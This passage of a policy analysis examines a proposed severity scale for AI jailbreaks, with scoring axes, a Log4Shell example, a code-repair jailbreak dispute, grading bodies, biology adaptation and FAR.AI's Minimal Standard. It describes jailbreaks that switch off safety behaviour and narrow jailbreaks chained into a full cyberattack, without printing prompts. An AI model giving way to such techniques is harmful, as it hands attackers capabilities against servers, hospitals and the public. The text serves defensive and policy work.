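| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
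| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or only a trusted reporter knows it | The technique is public or very easy to find |

Scorers add up the four scores and convert the total to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy or well known it is.

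Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. The score is lower if only some answers work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. This makes the scale more informative than an attack success rate, which can count a useless answer as a success.

Reviewers may raise the calculated severity level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

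*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two examples of how Anthropic rates jailbreaks. The company assigns level 4 to a public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and level 0 to a database attack copied from common tutorials.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, widely used software for recording what programs do. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers and became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model at different times and getting it to identify this flaw.

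Assuming no other tool or model could find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, the capability gain in this example is large. Scorers then add the other three axes. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth score would be zero, but reviewers could still raise the final level because the flaw was critical and the affected software was used almost everywhere.

Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the capability gain is zero. The scoring stops there and the jailbreak gets level 0, even though the model has produced the same output in both cases.

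This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but a score can't be interpreted without a date. A low score also doesn't show that the safeguards worked, since they failed equally in 2021 and today, and only the value of the output changed.

### Would the scale have settled the dispute?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding gets level 0 because weaker models could do the same work. An official who believed that the technique gave access to Mythos 5's best skills would score its capability gain as high, and the other scores would then matter. Discoverability would be high, since any programmer might ask a model to fix some code. Breadth might be high too, because the request applies to almost any program. The manual steps would lower the score for ease of weaponisation.

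The two sides could therefore have ended up at opposite ends of the scale because they disagreed about one axis. The scale would still have helped them identify which test to run.

Adding the scores creates another problem. Suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that testers report two jailbreaks.

- The first gives experts a dangerous new ability across a few tasks. It takes great skill to use, and only a trusted reporter knows it. It scores 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6.
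- The second gives slight help with a single flaw, but it is public and works at once. It scores 1 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 9.

The second jailbreak gets the higher total even though it offers an attacker very little. Reviewers could raise the level of the first, but they are not allowed to lower the level of the second. If somebody posted the first jailbreak online, its discoverability would rise to 4 and its total to 10, and a developer that had put off the repair would then face an emergency.

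The score also leaves out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The basic CVSS score has a similar weakness because it leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The US government no longer uses it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

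### A baseline that keeps moving

Severity on this scale falls as other models improve. In June, a jailbreak that released all of Mythos 5's hacking skill would have helped an attacker a lot. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. The same jailbreak would then have scored much lower, though a hospital under attack would have been no safer. The scale measures how much one more jailbreak adds to the danger, which helps a developer set priorities, but it is a poor measure of the total danger.

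Scorers also need a rule for which tools belong in the baseline. The draft counts weaker AI models as existing tools. If it also counts models that an attacker must first jailbreak, one company's poorly protected model lowers the severity scores for jailbreaks of every other company's models. If it doesn't, the scale will overstate what an attacker gains, because some capable models are easy to jailbreak.

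### Who should do the grading?

Anthropic drafted the scale, chose the comparison models and judged its own product. It showed the report to an outside expert and let CAISI test the safeguards, but other researchers couldn't rescore the finding without the evidence.

Gleave and co-authors complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to jailbreak reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, so an unknown researcher probably has even less influence.

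Resilient Cyber favours moving the scale to an industry body such as OWASP, a security organisation already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, so has an interest in its success, but the concern about companies grading themselves is reasonable.

CNAS wants the government to do the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then judge how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long agentic tasks, how dangerous the content it releases is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. Testing variants could have shown whether Amazon's technique worked on more than easy flaws. But the government isn't a neutral judge of every company either.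 Nolan reports that it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract.

Graders could make a jailbreak's severity rating easier to trust by publishing its score on each axis and the list of comparison models. Trusted outsiders could check the rest privately, so that the technique doesn't become public.

### When small findings add up

An attacker may need to find a flaw, write an exploit and then spread through a network. Three narrow jailbreaks could each get a model to help with one of those steps. Each could score low for breadth, yet together they would cover the whole attack.

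Under the draft, reviewers can raise a jailbreak's severity level if it combines with other open findings to make the overall risk materially worse, but someone has to notice the link. A finding that shows no capability gain is dropped at the first step of scoring, so reviewers may not look at it again. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which should help it spot combinations within its own product. The programme would not reveal an attacker who used a different company's model for each step. A central office that received reports about every model, as CNAS proposes, would have a better chance of detecting such an attacker.

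### Does the scale carry over to biology?

Anthropic wrote the scale for cybersecurity, and parts of it would need to change for biology. Capability gain would take much longer to measure. Anthropic could check the Amazon finding by giving the same code to other models, but to learn whether a jailbroken model helps people do laboratory work, researchers may need a trial like the one in 2025. That trial took eight weeks and still could not rule out a moderate benefit. A developer facing a new jailbreak can't wait that long, so it would have to rely on experts' estimates.

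The cyber scale also gives its highest scores for capability gain to jailbreaks that help experts. In biology, developers worry a great deal about novices, because far more people could attempt an attack if they no longer needed years of training. A biological scale should count a large benefit to novices as severe even if an expert would learn nothing.

Ease of weaponisation would also need a new definition. The draft measures it by how much effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. In biology, a jailbreak that worked on the first try could score highly for ease, even though its user would still need materials and practical skill and could be months from doing any harm.

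A jailbreak's breadth could be a misleading measure of its severity. If a would-be attacker is stuck on one difficult step, a narrow jailbreak that solves it may be more dangerous than a broad one that explains things already in textbooks.

The rule that zero gain ends the scoring is also riskier in biology. If scorers wrongly decide that a software exploit adds nothing, defenders may still be able to fix the flaw within days, but a similar mistake about a pathogen could be impossible to undo. A biological version could reserve level 0 for cases with strong evidence of no gain and give uncertain cases a provisional higher score.

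### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, published in July 2026, judges a model's safeguards as a whole by whether known kinds of attack still work. Version 1.0 requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably get the model to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

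Timm and colleagues chose this minimum because developers can reach it with publicly described defences that several companies already use. They say that meeting it does not guarantee security. Attackers can readily jailbreak a model that falls below it, in ways that better engineering would prevent.

The standard would probably have missed the Amazon finding, because a request to repair code is unlikely to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The standard also leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model could pass and still have a jailbreak that would count as critical on Anthropic's scale.

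Anthropic's scale has the opposite gap. It can grade only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported, so an untested model has no bad scores. It may also give level 0 to a universal jailbreak of a weak model, because the attacker gains nothing new. FAR.AI would fail that model for its poor safeguards, and the company would benefit from knowing about them before using the same safeguards on a stronger model.

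The same jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's scale as rival models become more capable. FAR.AI, by contrast, plans to update its standard as attacks, defences and models change, so a company that doesn't improve its defences may eventually fail to meet it.

### Changes since July

Anthropic has begun to use terms from its severity scale in product announcements. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said that neither its own tests nor outside ones had found evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". That statement covers only the top level of the scale, so the model could still have high-severity jailbreaks, which are one level below.

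In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a rating system that also resembles CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so developers may be moving towards a common scale. A scale from an industry body would make it easier to compare jailbreaks across companies, but it would still need graders from outside the industry to be credible in a dispute like the one over Fable 5.
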